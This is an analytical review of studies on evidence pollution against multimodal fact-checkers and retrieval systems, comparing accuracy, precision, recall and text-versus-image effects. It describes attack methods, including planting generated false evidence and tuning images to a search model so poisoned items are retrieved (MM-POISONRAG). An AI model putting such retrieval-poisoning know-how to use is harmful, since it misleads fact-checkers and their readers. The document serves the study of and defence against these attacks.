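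Yan and colleagues varied the amount of pollution on NewsCLIPpings. With 25% polluted evidence, CCN lost 5.06 points and SNIFFER lost 7.63. That is about two-fifths of CCN's loss in the main test and three-fifths of SNIFFER's. It is not entirely clear from the description what the 25% refers to. If it means that a quarter of the generated items were added to all the real ones, only about a fifth of the resulting list is polluted.

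Irrelevant evidence, by contrast, reduced TRUST-VL's accuracy only slightly until it made up more than half of the total. A false item that fits the caption supports a different verdict, so the first few may be enough to change a detector's output. In text-only tests of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy began to fall when misleading passages were only a small part of the evidence.

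Replacing real items with false ones takes good evidence away from the detector as well as giving it bad evidence. Yan and colleagues instead added false items, which kept the good evidence but roughly doubled the length of the list, so some of the drop in performance could come from length alone. A run with the same number of irrelevant items would settle this, as the random sentences did for Du and colleagues, but Yan and colleagues do not report one. The small loss in the TRUST-VL test makes it likely that content accounts for most of the drop, though that test kept the number of items fixed and used another detector.

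### Where the false items stand in the list

The order of the evidence can affect a language model's answer. In text-only question answering, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that models made better use of relevant passages at the end of the list. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) finds that the positions of both the relevant and the distracting passages matter. A planted item may therefore do more harm at the end of the list than in the middle, and moving it can also shift the good evidence.

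*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) directly tests the effect of document position on Mistral-7B, a small open model. One hostile document was placed at position 1, 25 or 50 in a list of 50. Under most of the methods compared, accuracy was lower when the document came later. The document contained instructions to the model, so the result may not carry over to false evidence.

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) put a single false document next to the question, near the end of the prompt. They repeated the test with the document at the beginning and at a random position, and their main conclusions held. When they planted several false documents, they placed them at random so that they would not all be next to the question.

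Yan and colleagues don't report the order in which their detectors received real and generated items. GPT-4o reads everything as one prompt, so a different order might have changed its loss somewhat. A test could average over several random orders, or run once with the false items first and once with them last and report the two results separately.

### Inserting items directly or making them win retrieval

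A researcher can put false items directly into the list of evidence that the model reads, or add them to the collection that the search draws from. Dekel and colleagues call the first an "in-set" test and the second "in-corpus". An in-set test measures how the model reacts to false evidence. An in-corpus test also measures how often the search retrieves that evidence, and performance usually drops less because some planted items never reach the model.

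Inserting false evidence directly into a system's input can lower accuracy much more than planting it in the collection the system searches. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduces a text-only fact-checking dataset whose collection contains misleading documents. It reports that at least one of them reached the results for 21.3% of claims when the system retrieved one document, and for 44.8% when it retrieved five. Suppose that direct insertion lowers accuracy by 12 points and that planted items would reach the results for 44.8% of claims. The expected drop over all claims is then about 5.4 points, provided that the affected claims are typical and receive as many false items as in the direct test.

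Yan and colleagues inserted their items directly, assuming that the attacker has already reached the results page. To support this assumption, they cite work by Hu, Sheng and colleagues on automated news recommendation, in which generated items could fill more than half of the top five places. But a recommender isn't a web search engine, and an image-caption check relies on two searches. A false text would have to appear on a page that carries the photograph, and a generated image would have to rank among the results for the caption. The losses of 10 to 16 points are best read as the damage after a successful attack, and the chance of success has yet to be measured.

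### Effects on human readers

Many fact-checkers show their evidence to a person, and polluted evidence may mislead that person too. Yan and colleagues asked 20 people to judge ten false image-caption pairs before and after reading polluted evidence. Of the initially correct judgements, 41.84% became wrong. Participants recognised 49.39% of the polluted items as AI-generated, and did much worse with text than with images.

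The study is too small to support a precise rate. Twenty people judging ten pairs gives at most 200 first judgements, and those about the same pair are not independent. One or two unusually persuasive examples could move the result by several points. All ten pairs were false, so the study can't show whether polluted evidence also makes people reject genuine pairs. No comparison group read irrelevant or genuine evidence before answering again, and some people may change their minds simply because they get a second chance. Yan and colleagues call for larger studies that cover more topics and control for what participants already know.

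Du and colleagues ran a larger test of whether people notice planted text, with 1,000 claims and three crowd workers for each. The workers saw five pieces of evidence per claim and picked out only 23.6% of the machine-written ones. When they labeled a piece machine-written, they were right 48.6% of the time. The planted text came from a 2019 model, and the test didn't measure whether the workers changed their minds about the claims.

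## Reading the damage as precision and recall

When planted evidence lowers a fact-checker's accuracy, the checker may be accepting more fakes or rejecting more genuine news. Both errors can lower accuracy by the same amount, but the first helps someone spreading a false caption and the second helps someone trying to discredit a true report. Recall shows which error has increased, and precision shows how far a user can trust the labels.

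### How DriftBench works

*Drifting Away from Truth* reports precision and recall for six systems on its benchmark, DriftBench. Li and colleagues took 2,000 real and 2,000 fake image-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings and used generative models to make variants of them. The benchmark has 16,000 items in eight equal groups. Two groups contain the original pairs. Three groups start from real pairs and have a new version of the image, a reworded caption, or both. Of the three that start from fake pairs, one has a new version of the image, one has an invented caption, and one has an invented caption with an image generated to match it.

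GPT-4o wrote the captions, and FLUX.1, an open image generator, made images showing roughly the same scenes as the original photographs. Three graduate students compared 160 altered pairs with the originals and judged that 98.6% of the real pairs and 96.6% of the fake ones had kept their meaning.

Altering the image also changes the evidence, because the search starts from the image. No news site has published the synthetic version, so the search may return pages about something similar. For a caption about Prince Harry's return to Afghanistan, the original photograph led to pages about his military service, while the altered one led to pages about helicopters.

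For the pollution test, Li and colleagues kept the altered images and added one misleading item generated by GPT-4o to the five search results, so about 17% of the evidence was polluted.

In one published example, a picture of a horse is paired with a caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson and his Cheltenham Gold Cup winner, Bobs Worth. The pair is fake, and the search had found only pages about horse breeding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, called the link between picture and caption fabricated. The researchers then added a sentence restating the caption to the top of the search results. Claude noted that this sentence matched the caption and found no obvious contradiction.

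The general-purpose models had some reason to rely on the planted item, because their prompt describes the evidence as titles of pages where the image has appeared. A planted title therefore looks like information about that image.

### Altered images and planted evidence

GPT-4o-mini's results show why the two changes need separate measurements.

| Test | Accuracy | Recall of real items | Recall of fake items |
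|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 83.3% | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| Altered images | 64.4% | 35.7% | 93.1% |
| Altered images and planted evidence | 44.6% | 3.3% | 86.0% |

Altering the images lowered accuracy by 18.9 points, and the entire loss was on real items. Recall of fakes rose slightly. The model had become more likely to label news as fake, including real news. Rewording the captions had almost no effect, and recall of real items was 74.7%.

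Some of that loss depends on a debatable labelling choice. DriftBench labels a true caption paired with a synthetic version of its photograph as "real", but a newsroom might well reject a synthetic picture presented as a photograph of Prince Harry. The graduate students checked whether the meaning had survived, not whether the picture was authentic. Even so, GPT-4o-mini gave a poor reason for rejecting the Harry pair, objecting that the caption didn't mention the helicopter.

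Planting evidence then cut GPT-4o-mini's recall of real items from 35.7% to 3.3%, and its recall of fakes from 93.1% to 86.0%. The model rejected nearly all genuine news but still caught most fakes. Li and colleagues did not plant evidence for the original images, so the damage may be smaller for ordinary photographs with good search results.

### Rebuilding the confusion table

Recall figures are enough to reconstruct the counts behind them. Suppose GPT-4o-mini judges 1,000 real and 1,000 fake items, all with altered images.

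| | Before pollution: labelled real | Before pollution: labelled fake | After pollution: labelled real | After pollution: labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real items | 357 | 643 | 33 | 967 |
| 1,000 fake items | 69 | 931 | 140 | 860 |
| Total | 426 | 1,574 | 173 | 1,827 |

Before pollution, 931 of the 1,574 "fake" labels are correct, a precision of 59.1%. After pollution, 860 of 1,827 are correct, or 47.1%. The precision of "real" falls much further, from 83.8% (357 of 426) to 19.1% (33 of 173). The published figures for "real" are 83.7% and 18.8%, which differ slightly because of rounding in the recall figures.

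With polluted evidence, the model loses 324 correct verdicts on real items and 71 on fake ones, so real items account for 82% of the loss. The attack's success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. The planted evidence changed the verdict to "fake" for about 91% of the 357 real items the model had classified correctly, but to "real" for only about 8% of the 931 fakes it had caught. These are net figures, and the true rates are higher if some verdicts changed in the other direction.

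After pollution, GPT-4o-mini labelled 91% of the items fake, and its F1 for the fake class was 60.8%. Labelling every item fake would have given a higher F1 of 66.7%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% on this test.

### When one post in ten is fake

Half the items in DriftBench are fake, which is far from typical of what people see online. The share of fakes, or prevalence, doesn't affect recall if the items are otherwise similar, but it has a large effect on precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, the precision of the "fake" label is

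$$P_{fake} = \frac{\pi R_{fake}}{\pi R_{fake} + (1-\pi)(1-R_{real})},$$

where $R_{fake}$ and $R_{real}$ are the recall of the two classes. The first term in the denominator counts fakes that the model catches, and the second counts real items that it wrongly calls fake.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 1,000 are fake. Before pollution, GPT-4o-mini flags 931 of the fakes and 5,787 (64.3%) of the 9,000 real posts. Only 931 of its 6,718 "fake" labels are right, a precision of 13.9%. After pollution, it flags 860 fakes and 8,703 real posts, and precision drops to 9.0%. Since 10% of all the posts are fake, a post labeled "fake" is then slightly less likely to be fake than one picked at random.

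After pollution, the "real" label is a better sign that a post is fake than the "fake" label is. Only 437 of the 10,000 posts are labeled "real", and 140 of those (32%) are fake.

The next table repeats the calculation for other prevalences, again with GPT-4o-mini's recall.

| Share of posts that are fake | Precision of "fake", original images | Altered images | Altered images and planted evidence |
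|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 78.9% | 59.1% | 47.1% |
| 25% | 55.4% | 32.6% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 29.3% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

A prevalence near 80% is plausible for a test set collected from fact-checking websites. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites counts in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's have a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". The same model can therefore look reliable on such a test set but be wrong about most of the posts it flags in a feed.

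For feeds, Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives rough figures. Professional fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, in a sample weighted towards posts with more views. About 25% of the TikTok sample contained false or misleading information, compared with 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. One in ten is a reasonable middle value, but probably high for an image-caption checker, because the sample covers only five contentious subjects, such as health and migration, and the figures include every kind of misinformation, most of which may not involve a misused photograph.

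Low prevalence lowers the precision of much better detectors too. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that stops 90% of deceptive interactions and wrongly interrupts only 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are deceptive, the system makes 900 correct interventions and 990 mistaken ones, so its precision is 47.6%. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible prevalences because nobody knows the true prevalence exactly.

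The fall from 13.9% to 9.0% also assumes that someone has planted evidence against every post, but an attacker is more likely to target a few. If a tenth of the posts had polluted evidence and were otherwise typical, the precision of "fake" would drop only to 13.2%. Figures for a whole feed can therefore look almost normal while the targeted posts get wrong verdicts, which is a reason to report the attack success rate separately.

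### Six systems, three of them below 50%

Planted evidence affected the six systems very differently. All figures below are for altered images, so they measure only the effect the planted item added.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Recall of real items | Recall of fake items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 44.6% | 19.8 | 35.7% → 3.3% | 93.1% → 86.0% |
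| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 66.7% | 5.7 | 53.5% → 45.4% | 91.4% → 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 63.7% | 37.2% | 26.5 | 62.7% → 23.2% | 64.7% → 51.2% |
| CMIE | 72.4% | 66.8% | 5.6 | 72.8% → 66.2% | 72.1% → 67.3% |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% | 70.3% | 3.2 | 76.0% → 73.4% | 71.1% → 67.1% |
| LEMMA | 68.9% | 41.9% | 27.0 | 83.1% → 43.2% | 54.7% → 40.7% |

On balanced data, a program that guesses at random or always gives the same label is right half the time. An accuracy clearly below 50% therefore means that the program's labels are negatively correlated with the truth. Someone who reversed every verdict from Qwen-VL would be right 62.8% of the time, but doing this in practice would require knowing which claims an attacker had targeted.

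Accuracy on balanced data is the average of the two recalls, so a score below 50% means that $R_{fake} + R_{real} < 1$. The model then applies the "fake" label to a larger share of real items than of fake ones, so the precision of "fake" is lower than the prevalence, whatever the prevalence is. This is why every figure in the last column of the prevalence table is lower than the prevalence in its row.

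Irrelevant evidence would normally pull a detector's score towards 50%, because it doesn't depend on the right answer. Li and colleagues designed their evidence to oppose the right answer, so a model that always followed it would score 0%. Chance is unlikely to explain the low scores, because random variation would be only about 1.5 points either way if the test used all 4,000 pairs with altered images.

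GPT-4o-mini and LEMMA have similar accuracies after pollution, 44.6% and 41.9%, but they fail differently. GPT-4o-mini calls almost everything fake. LEMMA still uses both labels about equally often, but it mislabels most real items and most fake ones. An operator would quickly notice a checker that rejected 97% of genuine news, whereas LEMMA's errors are harder to spot because its mix of labels looks normal.

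LEMMA had the largest drop of the six detectors, with F1 falling by 30.0 points for real items and 22.5 for fake ones. This contradicts the paper's discussion, in which Li and colleagues say CMIE and LEMMA stay more stable because they filter evidence. CMIE did lose only 5.6 points. LEMMA's filter removes only irrelevant results, so it may have let the planted item through.

The accuracies above differ from those in the preprint's main table on pollution, which repeats the results for altered images. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 corrects that table. The preprint's appendix confirms the correction, since the two recalls for each system average to the corrected accuracy. The average fall of 14.8 points in F1 in the abstract also comes from the altered images, not from the planted evidence.

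SNIFFER's accuracy dropped 3.2 points on DriftBench, which added a single item of evidence. It dropped 12 to 14 points on the main benchmarks of Yan and colleagues, who added roughly as much generated evidence as the search had found. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that SNIFFER resists pollution in general.

### Opposite failures on VERITE

Yan and colleagues' results also show that two detectors can lose similar accuracy through opposite errors. On VERITE, pollution lowered CCN's accuracy by 11.3 points and GPT-4o's by 13.2, but the changes in their F1 scores for each class differed far more.

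| Detector | VERITE, real | VERITE, fake | NewsCLIPpings, real | NewsCLIPpings, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | −2.87 | −35.67 | −7.81 | −19.55 |
| RED-DOT | −13.74 | −17.15 | −17.43 | −7.20 |
| SNIFFER | −11.44 | −17.64 | −11.45 | −13.47 |
| GPT-4o | −20.47 | −8.44 | −11.89 | −7.78 |

Yan and colleagues' conclusion that pollution makes false claims harder to detect than true ones holds for CCN and SNIFFER. GPT-4o shows the reverse on both benchmarks, and the class RED-DOT detects less well depends on the benchmark.

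A drop in F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall fell. The counts can be recovered, though, because accuracy gives the total number of errors, $E$. If a detector labels $c$ items of a class correctly, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{F_1 E}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

After pollution, CCN made about 292 errors on the 662 VERITE claims, and its F1 for the fake class was 25.81%. This means it caught about 51 fake pairs ($c \approx 51$), or 16% of them if the set contains 324, as the make-up of VERITE suggests. The same calculation gives the other figures.

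| | Recall of fakes, clean | Recall of fakes, polluted | Precision of "fake", clean | Precision of "fake", polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 53% | 16% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 74% | 60% |

CCN's "fake" labels stayed about as reliable as before, but the detector rarely assigned them. GPT-4o caught as many fakes as before but rejected many more real pairs, so its recall of the real class fell from 73% to 45%.

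The way the two systems work may explain the difference. CCN measures how well the evidence matches the claim, so even a text that denies the caption may count as a match. GPT-4o can recognize the denial, but contradictory evidence may also make it more likely to reject genuine pairs. GPT-4o is also a far larger model, and this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of method.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much worse at recognising real news, although the two studies used different kinds of pollution. Not all general-purpose models decline this much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 8.1 points of recall on real items in DriftBench.

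### Automatic labels and human review

Whether CCN's or GPT-4o's failure is worse depends on how the verdict is used. Suppose each detector judges 1,000 posts, 100 of them fake, and keeps the recall it had on VERITE.

| | Fakes flagged, of 100 | Real posts flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| CCN, clean evidence | 53 | 175 |
| CCN, polluted evidence | 16 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, clean evidence | 83 | 246 |
| GPT-4o, polluted evidence | 84 | 495 |

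If a platform shows the labels to readers automatically, GPT-4o's failure is more visible. With polluted evidence, GPT-4o would mark more than half of all genuine posts as fake. CCN would wrongly mark only 49 genuine posts, fewer than with clean evidence, but would leave 84 of the 100 fakes without a warning.

Wrong labels change how much people trust headlines. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 American adults check political headlines with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and searched the web (*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*). Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after using the chatbot. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by an average of 0.96 points in one experiment and 1.02 in the other. When it wrongly called a false headline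 true, trust rose by an average of 0.45 and 0.27 points, respectively.

By this measure, wrongly rejecting a true headline did at least twice as much harm as wrongly accepting a false one. The estimate is rough because a small number of headlines probably produced most of the errors. The chatbots were right about most headlines and tended to repeat the same verdict on the same headline. A change in trust is also an incomplete measure of harm, since a single false post about a medicine could matter more than many mistaken warnings on trivial news.

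*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect earlier with a weaker model, ChatGPT 3.5. Among participants who saw the model's verdicts, belief in true headlines that it had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than among participants who saw no verdicts.

A third label, "unsure", would let a checker avoid some of these errors, but readers don't treat it as neutral. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, it raised belief in false headlines by 9 points. In two experiments by He and colleagues, however, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines. It lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other.

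When the verdict only decides which posts a person will check, a false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, but a missed fake may never reach a reviewer. Recall of fakes then matters more than precision, so CCN's failure is the more serious one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect fabricated citations, bases the choice between precision and recall on prevalence, the relative seriousness of the two errors and the number of cases that reviewers can handle. It favours high recall when a miss is very serious or when people can filter out the false alarms.

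If the "fake" label has precision $P$, acting on a flag is worthwhile when a missed fake does more than $(1-P)/P$ times as much harm as a false alarm. For GPT-4o-mini, when one in ten items is fake, this threshold is about 2.4 with original images, 6 with altered images and 10 after pollution.

Reviewers can also check only a limited number of posts. Suppose a team checks 100 posts a day, picked at random from those that GPT-4o-mini has flagged. It would find about 29 fakes a day with original images, 14 with altered images and 9 after pollution. If it picked posts at random from the whole feed instead, it would find 10. High recall is of little use here because, after pollution, the model flags 96% of all posts, and reviewers still have to separate the fakes from the rest.

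*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) proposes a review queue that keeps a post's expected spread separate from a score based on how people reply to it. A post that is likely to spread widely can still get a reviewer's attention when the reply score is ambiguous, and a low spread forecast doesn't count as proof that a post is safe. If the queue also used a fact-checker's verdict as a separate signal, a fake post with a high spread forecast could still reach a human reviewer after planted evidence had led the checker to accept it.

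## Finding whether polluted text or polluted images do the harm

In the main test by Yan and colleagues, both the text and the pictures contained generated items, so the total loss of accuracy doesn't show which kind caused it. Separating their effects takes four runs on the same claims: clean evidence, polluted text with clean pictures, polluted pictures with clean text, and both polluted. They ran all four on the same detectors. The table gives the accuracy each detector lost, in percentage points.

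| Detector | NewsCLIPpings: text | Images | Both | VERITE: text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 9.16 | 2.17 | 12.50 | 8.19 | 3.84 | 11.33 |
| RED-DOT | 9.42 | 5.13 | 11.23 | 11.65 | 6.80 | 15.54 |
| SNIFFER | 10.30 | 6.60 | 12.43 | 8.53 | 5.75 | 14.28 |
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 4.79 | 9.55 | 10.11 | 8.89 | 13.24 |

Polluted text did more harm than polluted images in all eight comparisons. The gap was widest for CCN on NewsCLIPpings, at 7 points. For GPT-4o on VERITE, the gap was 1.2 points, or about eight claims out of 662, which could be chance.

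The losses from polluting text alone and images alone usually don't add up to the loss from polluting both. For GPT-4o on NewsCLIPpings, the separate losses sum to 13.0 points, but polluting both caused a loss of only 9.6, presumably because either kind alone was enough to spoil some of the same verdicts. This matters when deciding what to clean first. Starting from fully polluted evidence, removing the generated images would recover 1.3 points for GPT-4o, and removing the generated text would recover 4.8.

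### Why text did more damage

Yan and colleagues suggest that detectors depend more on text because it carries more meaning, such as the relationships between people. For example, a sentence can state that Nick Clegg was in Oldham with his deputy, but a picture of three men in suits doesn't give their names, the town or the date.

How a detector handles pictures may widen the gap. In this test, SNIFFER received the retrieved pictures as short descriptions written by InstructBLIP. These left out the names and faces that might have helped or misled the detector. For the photograph of Tim Henman at a funeral, SNIFFER cited descriptions of a man in a suit and tie talking to another man and counted them as relevant, though they would fit thousands of news photographs.

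The generated texts could support or contradict the caption, whereas the generated images were variations on the claim's own photograph and added nothing new about the event. The choice of image generator also mattered, as pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E did more harm to SNIFFER. The table therefore compares two particular ways of making false evidence, and a different way of generating images might narrow the gap between text and images. Quantity doesn't explain the gap, at least on VERITE, where each claim came with about three generated texts and thirteen generated images.

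Accuracy and F1 together reveal which verdicts changed. These are the approximate recall figures for VERITE, assuming 338 real and 324 fake pairs.

| Evidence | CCN, real | CCN, fake | GPT-4o, real | GPT-4o, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81% | 53% | 73% | 83% |
| Polluted images | 79% | 47% | 59% | 78% |
| Polluted text | 93% | 23% | 55% | 81% |
| Both | 95% | 16% | 45% | 84% |

Polluted text causes almost all of CCN's failure to catch fakes, but polluted text and images both contribute to GPT-4o's rejection of real pairs. The images' effect on GPT-4o is surprising, because near-copies of the claim's photograph should make a pair look more genuine, as they did slightly for CCN. GPT-4o may have detected signs that the images were AI-made, though nobody has checked this. The 20 people in Yan and colleagues' human study recognised 73.8% of the generated images as AI-made, but only 29.8%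 of the generated texts.

### False text that the search never finds

A study of question answering seems to contradict all this. In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that answers written questions using a collection of captioned pictures. For each question, they added one false item to the collection. In one series of tests, the caption was false and only the picture changed. The table gives the results for 125 questions. For each question, the system retrieved a single item and LLaVA-1.6, an open model from 2024, wrote the answer.

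| Picture attached to the false caption | False item retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank picture | 0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Unrelated photograph | 0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| Genuine photograph for that question | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Generated picture that matches the caption | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| Matching picture, tuned to the search model | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

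Without an attack, the system answered 59.2% correctly. False text with a blank or unrelated picture achieved nothing, because the system never retrieved it.

The contrast between 0% and 88.8% needs two qualifications. The higher figure required an attacker who knew the search model and adjusted the image to suit it, while an ordinary matching picture reached 36.0%. The 0% was nearly inevitable because this system ranks items by comparing the question with the pictures alone, so no caption could have moved a blank picture up the list.

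Ha and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested different stages. Yan and colleagues inserted their items directly, so the images did not affect whether the text was retrieved. In Ha and colleagues' test, the image had to rank high enough in the search to be retrieved before the model could read its caption. Text can therefore still determine a system's verdict, even though images can determine which evidence it retrieves.

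The row for the genuine photograph complicates the claim about belief. The system retrieved the false caption for 43.2% of questions, yet it gave the attacker's answer no more often than when it retrieved nothing false. Many of these questions ask about something visible, such as the colour of a dress, and Ha and colleagues describe the model as reading both the picture and the caption, so it seems to have relied on the picture. When the picture and caption supported the same false answer, the model gave that answer in half to two-thirds of the cases where it received the item.

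The obvious way to attack an image-caption checker is to publish the genuine photograph with a false caption, because the checker finds text by searching for the photograph. The picture gives much less protection against this attack, because a news photograph seldom shows which event it comes from and so usually contains nothing that contradicts the false text.

### A clear picture against a false sentence

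Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested cases where the picture does contain the answer. Their questions are about everyday photographs, such as what animal is in the picture, what colour the bus is, or whether the cup is on or under the table. Each question comes with a "retrieved" document, usually a caption that contains the right answer. The researchers made false documents by replacing the answer with a similar one, such as another animal, and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged.

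The test covered four small open models and 2,000 of these questions. With a clear picture and a correct document, all four scored about 93% or 94%. Under difficult conditions, their average accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%, but these averages include blurred and cropped pictures shown without any document. Accuracy was lower with misleading text alone.

| Model | Correct document | False document | Correct document plus 20 false ones |
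|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7% | 54% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2% | 44% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9% | 32% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5% | 24% | 20.2% |

The photograph was clear in every column, so the models could have answered without the documents. Adding one false document alongside the correct one lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 points. The accuracy of a newer closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 96.8% to 60.2% on 500 of the questions when the only document was false.

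The high scores with a correct document depend heavily on its text. When the researchers heavily blurred the picture but kept the correct text, accuracy was 95% to 97%, slightly higher than with a clear picture.

Basavaraj and Chandel also asked whether the models give each source the weight it deserves. A model that can barely see the picture should follow the document, and following it is then no error. For each question they offered the model two answers, the picture's and the document's, and recorded how strongly it preferred the document's answer as a logarithm of the odds. Let $x_I$ be the change in that number when the model sees only the picture, $x_T$ the change when it sees only the document (with a blank grey image), and $y$ the change when it sees both. They then fitted

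$$y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T.$$

If the two sources are independent, their log-odds add under Bayes' rule, so both weights should be 1. A ratio $w_T/w_I$ above 1 means that the model gives text too much weight relative to the image.

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
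| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Suppose the picture alone makes a model favour the right answer by 20 to 1, and the false document alone makes it favour the wrong one by 10 to 1. Ideal weights would leave the right answer ahead by 2 to 1. With InternVL3's weights it leads by about 3.6 to 1, and with LLaVA-1.6's by only 1.1 to 1. The weights are only a rough description, since simple addition with ideal weights accounts for 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' actual preferences.

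A model may also repeat a document's claim because it is biased toward a particular word. To check this, the researchers matched questions in pairs. For example, one question has a picture of a dog and text that mentions a cat, and the other has a picture of a cat and text that mentions a dog. A model that answers "cat" both times is following neither source. Models gave the same answer to both questions in 28% to 41% of the 816 pairs, depending on the model. LLaVA-1.6 did this as often as it consistently followed the text. A test that used only one question from each pair would have counted many of these answers as trust in the text.

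### When the model already knows the answer

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark, MMKC-Bench, tests models on evidence that conflicts with their internal knowledge. The researchers first recorded each model's answer without any conflicting evidence. They then showed it another image of the same subject with a false description, such as one calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower, and asked again.

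All three models in Jia and colleagues' main comparison kept their own answer more often than they switched to the false one. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its answer 67% of the time and switched 30% of the time. The figures were 66% and 27% for GPT-4o mini, and 49% and 41% for InternVL3-8B. They conclude that multimodal models rely more on internal knowledge than on external evidence, unlike text-only models in earlier studies.

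The averages combine kinds of question with sharply different results. For questions the models had to answer in their own words, the next table shows how often each model kept its answer and how often it followed the false evidence.

| Model | Naming the subject: kept | Followed | Facts about the subject: kept | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66% | 20% | 26% | 62% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60% | 19% | 27% | 53% |
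| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 2% | 36% | 47% |

The models resisted a false name for something they could recognise. But on facts that no picture shows, such as a person's year of birth, all three followed the false evidence more often than they kept their own answer, because they had less other information to use. Two false items had more influence than one, even though the two gave different wrong answers. With two, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B followed the false evidence in at least half of their open answers across all kinds of question.

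The choice of subjects also made it easier for models to rely on memory. Jia and colleagues asked a language model for the most prominent people, buildings and brands, which a VLM is likely to know best. Many news captions involve minor figures and recent events, for which a model has no remembered answer to counter polluted evidence.

### The same words as text and as a picture

In all these experiments, the text and the image contain different information, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the content or to its form. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content. They took a passage that contradicts a model's answer to a question and presented it either as ordinary text or as an image of that text in black letters on white. They tested 13 models on two question sets, keeping only the questions that a model had answered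 the same way five times without help.

When given a single passage, most models followed it slightly more often if it appeared as an image than as plain text. The difference was a few points for most of the open models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), it was 32 points on one collection and 20 on the other, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026), it was 11 and 2.5 points. The two LLaVA models followed the passage more often as plain text on both collections.

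Lee and colleagues then gave the models a text and a picture of a text, each supporting a different wrong answer. This time the order mattered a great deal. On ConflictQA, whose false passages a language model wrote from scratch, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually favoured whichever came last. It preferred the text by 59 points when the picture came first, and the picture by 63 points when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models changed their preference with the order on ConflictQA, and six did on the other collection, whose false passages differ from the originals only in the answer.

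The way a program cuts up an image before the model sees it can make the model favor text or images. Lee and colleagues measured this preference on a scale from −100 (only the text has influence) to 100 (only the image does). Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10. When they prepared its images the way LLaVA does, without retraining it, the score dropped to −37, close to LLaVA's own −35. They conclude that the preference depends more on the test setup than on any fixed property of the model. They tested no photographs, so the conclusion applies most directly to screenshots, scans and web pages captured as images.

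A fact-checker's image search can return a screenshot of a headline or a post, which names people and places as clearly as an article does. If text does more harm because it states relationships, a planted screenshot could do similar harm even though it counts as an image. Yan and colleagues' images were all variations on photographs, so their result for images does not cover screenshots.

### What explains the disagreement

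Most of the conflict between these studies disappears once one asks what the false text was up against.

| Study | What opposed the false text | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Real search results and a photograph that seldom shows who, where or when | Text did more harm than images |
| Ha and colleagues, genuine photograph | A picture that often shows the answer | The picture |
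| Basavaraj and Chandel | A picture that shows the answer | Text for the two LLaVA models, the picture more often for InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL |
| Jia and colleagues | Memory of famous subjects | Memory for names, text for facts in open answers |
| Lee and colleagues | The same kind of passage as a picture | Often whichever came last |

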